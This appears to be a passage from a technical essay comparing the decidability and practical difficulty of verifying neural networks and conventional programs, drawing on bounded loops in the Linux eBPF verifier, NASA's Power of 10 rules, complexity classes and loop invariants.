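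An example from the University of Otago's course page *NASA has a list of 10 rules for software development* shows how much the last premise matters. It has ten nested loops, each with a limit of one billion, so a program of about a dozen lines runs for 10^90 rounds, or on the order of 10^73 years at one nanosecond per round. Checking such programs is still decidable, because the limits are constants. But if we measure length before unrolling, the problem is no longer in NP. With exact real numbers, a short program can store a Turing machine's tape as fractions, as in the previous section, and run the machine for exponentially many steps. This makes checking NEXPTIME-complete, which is provably harder than NP. The same would be true of network verification if a query could specify "repeat this layer 2^1000 times".

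Albarghouthi comes close to this view by calling networks "ugly programs" and expecting proofs about them to resemble the earliest program proofs. In 1949, Turing proved that a routine for computing factorials always stops with the right result. He proved a small lemma about each instruction and then combined the lemmas. The comparison is about methods of proof, however, and does not address decidability.

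Cordeiro and colleagues also argue that the divide is less fundamental than people thought, but for a different reason. A network can't learn robustness from examples alone, because robustness also concerns inputs that are not in the training data. Somebody has to state the requirement, as for a program, which weakens the common contrast between programs that people write and networks that learn from examples.

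Cordeiro and colleagues add that networks usually run inside larger programs. For example, a program might convert distances and speeds into scaled numbers, pass them to a network, and turn the lowest score into a steering command. A requirement on the whole system is about distances and commands, so proving it means covering the surrounding code as well as the network.

Sälzer and Lange distinguish the length of a program's run from the width of a network's space of values. This suggests that the contrast is more than a choice of what to analyse, but their distinction separates networks only from programs with loops and discrete data. A loop-free program over real numbers also has a fixed length and a continuous space of inputs, so the distinction does not separate it from a network.

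### Whose bound is it?

A feedforward network has a fixed number of layers regardless of the analysis. A bounded model checker often stops at a depth the analyst chose, although the program may run longer. Even if both are called "bounded", finding no error proves the property for the network, but proves it for the program only if an unwinding assertion rules out further iterations.

This objection applies to programs that the analyst has cut short, but not to programs bounded by design. Linux has a large collection of programs bounded by design. Its eBPF system lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic. A verifier checks each program before the kernel runs it. As Corbet explained in *Bounded loops in BPF programs* (2018), an attacker could hang the machine with a program that never ends, so the verifier at that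 time rejected every program with a loop. Programmers who needed a loop had to let the compiler unroll it first.

Starovoitov (2019) relaxed this rule in the kernel patch *bpf*. The verifier now follows a loop round by round, much as it would follow an unrolled copy. It rejects the program if it detects that a loop has returned to exactly the same state, because the loop would then never end. It also rejects the program after processing one million instructions without finishing. In one of Starovoitov's examples, a loop adds 1 to a number until the number reaches one million. Each round takes two instructions, so the verifier reaches its limit halfway through and rejects the loop, even though it would end.

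This limit has a different effect from the depth bound in bounded model checking. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the verifier accepts a program only if it has explored every round of such a loop.

The rules have more exceptions than this outline suggests. Starovoitov's patch allowed loops only for privileged users, and the Linux kernel documentation's page *eBPF verifier* still describes the original ban. Newer kernels also accept some loops without unrolling them completely:

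- According to the eBPF Docs, a function called `bpf_loop` can repeat a piece of code up to 2^23 times (about 8 million). The function itself guarantees that the loop ends, so the verifier doesn't have to check each round.
- Other loops go through a collection of kernel objects, and the kernel guarantees that the collection ends. Gbadamosi and colleagues explain that the verifier explores such a loop until further rounds lead only to situations it has already covered. The result works like an invariant.

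Unrolling nested loops takes a lot of computation. Zingerman (2026), in *bpf verifier scalar evolution progress*, describes work to avoid this by checking ordinary loops with a range for each value that is widened to cover all iterations at once. So even for programs that always end, developers are adopting methods that the analysis of a feedforward network doesn't need.

The eBPF verifier also rejects some safe programs, so it doesn't decide safety exactly. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example from an older version. The verifier's record of a number's bits showed that it was exactly 15, but a separate record gave its range as 0 to 15. At a branch for numbers up to 10, the verifier used only the range, so it explored a path that no run could take. Such mistakes can make it reject a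 valid program or use up its instruction limit. One production incident cut off the network connections of an entire cluster of machines. Vishwanathan and colleagues fixed the problem with a fast check for contradictions between the two records.

Safety-critical code can also be bounded by design. Holzmann (2006), in *The Power of 10*, proposed ten rules for such code while working at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. One requires every loop to have a fixed upper limit on its iterations that a tool can easily prove. Others ban recursion and forbid the program to allocate memory after startup.

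Some loops have no natural bound, such as one that follows a linked list to its end. Holzmann recommends adding a bound and making the program report an error if the loop exceeds it. The bound is then part of the program and applies to every run, whether or not anyone verifies the code.

Holzmann makes an exception for loops that should never end, such as a task scheduler's, but a tool should be able to prove that they can't stop. A program that follows the rules may therefore consist of bounded code inside an endless loop, as it does when a neural network runs repeatedly to control a machine.

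These examples show that a bound can be as much a property of a program as of a network, but not that most programs have one. Every feedforward network is bounded automatically, while programmers have to accept restrictions to get the same guarantee.

Analysts of networks also set limits, but on the inputs rather than the number of steps. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the inputs a network will receive in operation usually have no mathematical definition. The most common substitute is a set of small regions around the training examples. A proof of robustness for those regions covers every step of the network's computation, but the network may still make an error on an image outside them.

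### The finite-memory objection

Every physical computer has finite memory, so any program running on it has finitely many states, which makes checking it decidable. On this view, the contrast disappears even for programs with loops.

The argument is correct, but the number of states makes it nearly useless in practice. An eBPF program can write to ten registers of 64 bits each. These alone have 2^640 combinations of values, or about 4.6 × 10^192. For a computer with eight gigabytes of memory, the number of states has more than 20 billion digits. A checker that relies on a repeated state may have to run for longer than any computer could.

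In *Comments on "Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel"* (2019), on the Linux news site LWN, one reader argues that a program that takes years is as bad for an engineer as one that never halts. The same is true of a verifier, such as one that tries all 2^300 activation patterns of a network.

Finite memory also changes what a proof covers. If we prove a sorting program correct for every state of an eight-gigabyte machine, the proof may not hold on a machine with sixteen. Programmers usually want the program to work for lists of any length, and we can express that requirement using a model with unlimited memory.

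Even with finite memory, loops affect worst-case complexity. Suppose a program has m bits of memory and receives no new input after it starts. An algorithm can try each starting state and run the program for 2^m steps, which is long enough to visit every state reachable from that start. The algorithm stores only the starting state, the current state and a step counter, so polynomial memory is enough. In this setting, checking programs with loops is PSPACE-complete, while checking loop-free ones is NP-complete.

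For networks with a fixed number of bits, adding a loop raises the complexity of checking from NP-complete to PSPACE-complete, just as it does for programs. This is because ReLUs can reproduce logic gates, so a network in a loop can carry out the steps of any machine with m bits of memory. Most researchers believe that NP and PSPACE are different, but nobody has proved it.

### Classes and single programs

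Undecidability is a property of a class of programs, but an engineer usually wants to check one program, and the answer for that program may be easy to find. For example, an error statement placed after "while true, do nothing" is obviously unreachable. So the undecidability of program verification is no reason to expect a particular program to be harder to check than a particular network.

This is right, and the NP-completeness of network verification likewise predicts little about any single trained network.

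The class of programs still matters to people who build tools. A developer can guarantee that a verifier for ReLU networks will answer every query, given enough time and memory, but nobody can guarantee this for a tool that accepts all programs. On some programs, such a tool must run forever, stop without an answer or require help.

Proofs about loops often rely on an invariant. *Learning Nonlinear Loop Invariants with Gated Continuous Logic Networks* (2020) explains that finding a strong enough invariant is undecidable in general, and presents a neural network that learns possible invariants from records of a program's runs. Checking a given invariant can be much easier, and is decidable when the loop has linear arithmetic, a loop-free body and a linear invariant.

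Teuber and colleagues prove a similar result for their method. Once an expert supplies the invariant and the condition for safe actions, the remaining query is decidable if the network consists of polynomial pieces. So the decidability of a control-loop problem depends partly on whether the invariant is given.

Even for a single program, the question of whether it stops can also have a definite answer that nobody can prove from the usual axioms of set theory. Imagine a program that lists every proof from those axioms and stops if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program never stops. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, their consistency then can't be proved from the axioms themselves, so neither can the fact that the program runs forever.

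This can't happen with a ReLU network or a loop-free program with linear arithmetic, because checking every activation pattern or path gives a finite proof of any property that holds. So the difference is again between programs with and without unbounded loops, not between programs and networks.

### What "just a loop-free program" leaves out

A trained network is still very unlike the code people write, and someone could raise this as an objection even after accepting all these results. The network computes a continuous function, every neuron may depend on hundreds of others, and it has no named parts with a purpose that a programmer could state. These differences mainly affect how hard the network is to verify in practice.

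Continuity is the least important of the three. Many ordinary programs also compute continuous functions of real numbers, such as the force a brake should apply. Continuity can help a verifier. Suppose the output changes by at most ten times the largest change to any input. If the output at a tested point is at least 1 below the limit, then changing each input by up to 0.1 can't push it over the limit. Five such tests cover one input between 0 and 1, but covering ten such inputs with the same spacing takes 5^10 tests, or almost ten million. This difficulty comes from the number of inputs, so an ordinary program with ten real inputs has it too.

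Dense connections are a more serious obstacle. In ordinary code, a verifier can often delete the statements that don't affect the property, but fully connected layers rarely allow this. In the aircraft networks, for example, there are 2,500 weights between two layers of 50 ReLUs. The verifier can't leave anything out unless many of these weights are 0 or the bounds show that some ReLUs are always off.

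Programmers also divide their code into procedures. Holzmann's rules limit each procedure to about 60 lines, so that people can understand and verify it as a unit, and require an average of at least two assertions per procedure. These assertions can state what must be true when a procedure starts and what it guarantees when it finishes. A verifier can then check each procedure once and use only its guarantee wherever the program calls it.

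Nobody writes such guarantees for the inside of a network. Cordeiro and colleagues note that VNN-LIB, the standard language for network queries, can't express properties of hidden neurons. A programmer could still put an assertion after any line of the network's C code, but knowing what to assert is harder, because training doesn't give each neuron a documented purpose.

The network for max(x1, x2) shows what a useful assertion would look like. With both inputs between 0 and 1, the first layer satisfies:

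    h1 + h2 ≤ 1  and  h3 = 0

The output is h1 + h2 − h3, so the property y ≤ 1 follows. This assertion divides the proof into two easy parts, but we found it by looking at how the next layer uses the values. With other weights in that layer, we might need a different combination of h1, h2 and h3. The interval bounds on h1 and h2 are easier to find but prove only y ≤ 2.

Network verifiers partly make up for the missing assertions by computing bounds for every neuron. These bounds serve the same purpose as Turing's lemmas about individual instructions, except that an algorithm finds them.

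Some programs also lack helpful structure. Code that a tool generates from a circuit may contain thousands of assignments and no meaningful procedures. A verifier for such code can't rely on a programmer's explanations either.

In other respects, programs are harder to check than networks. According to Gbadamosi and colleagues, the eBPF verifier has to check not only that a program terminates, but also that it stays within its memory, releases the resources it acquires, avoids deadlocks and keeps kernel information secret. A ReLU network's mathematical description has no pointers, locks or resources to release. The network also repeats the same few operations in every layer, which suits graphics processors.
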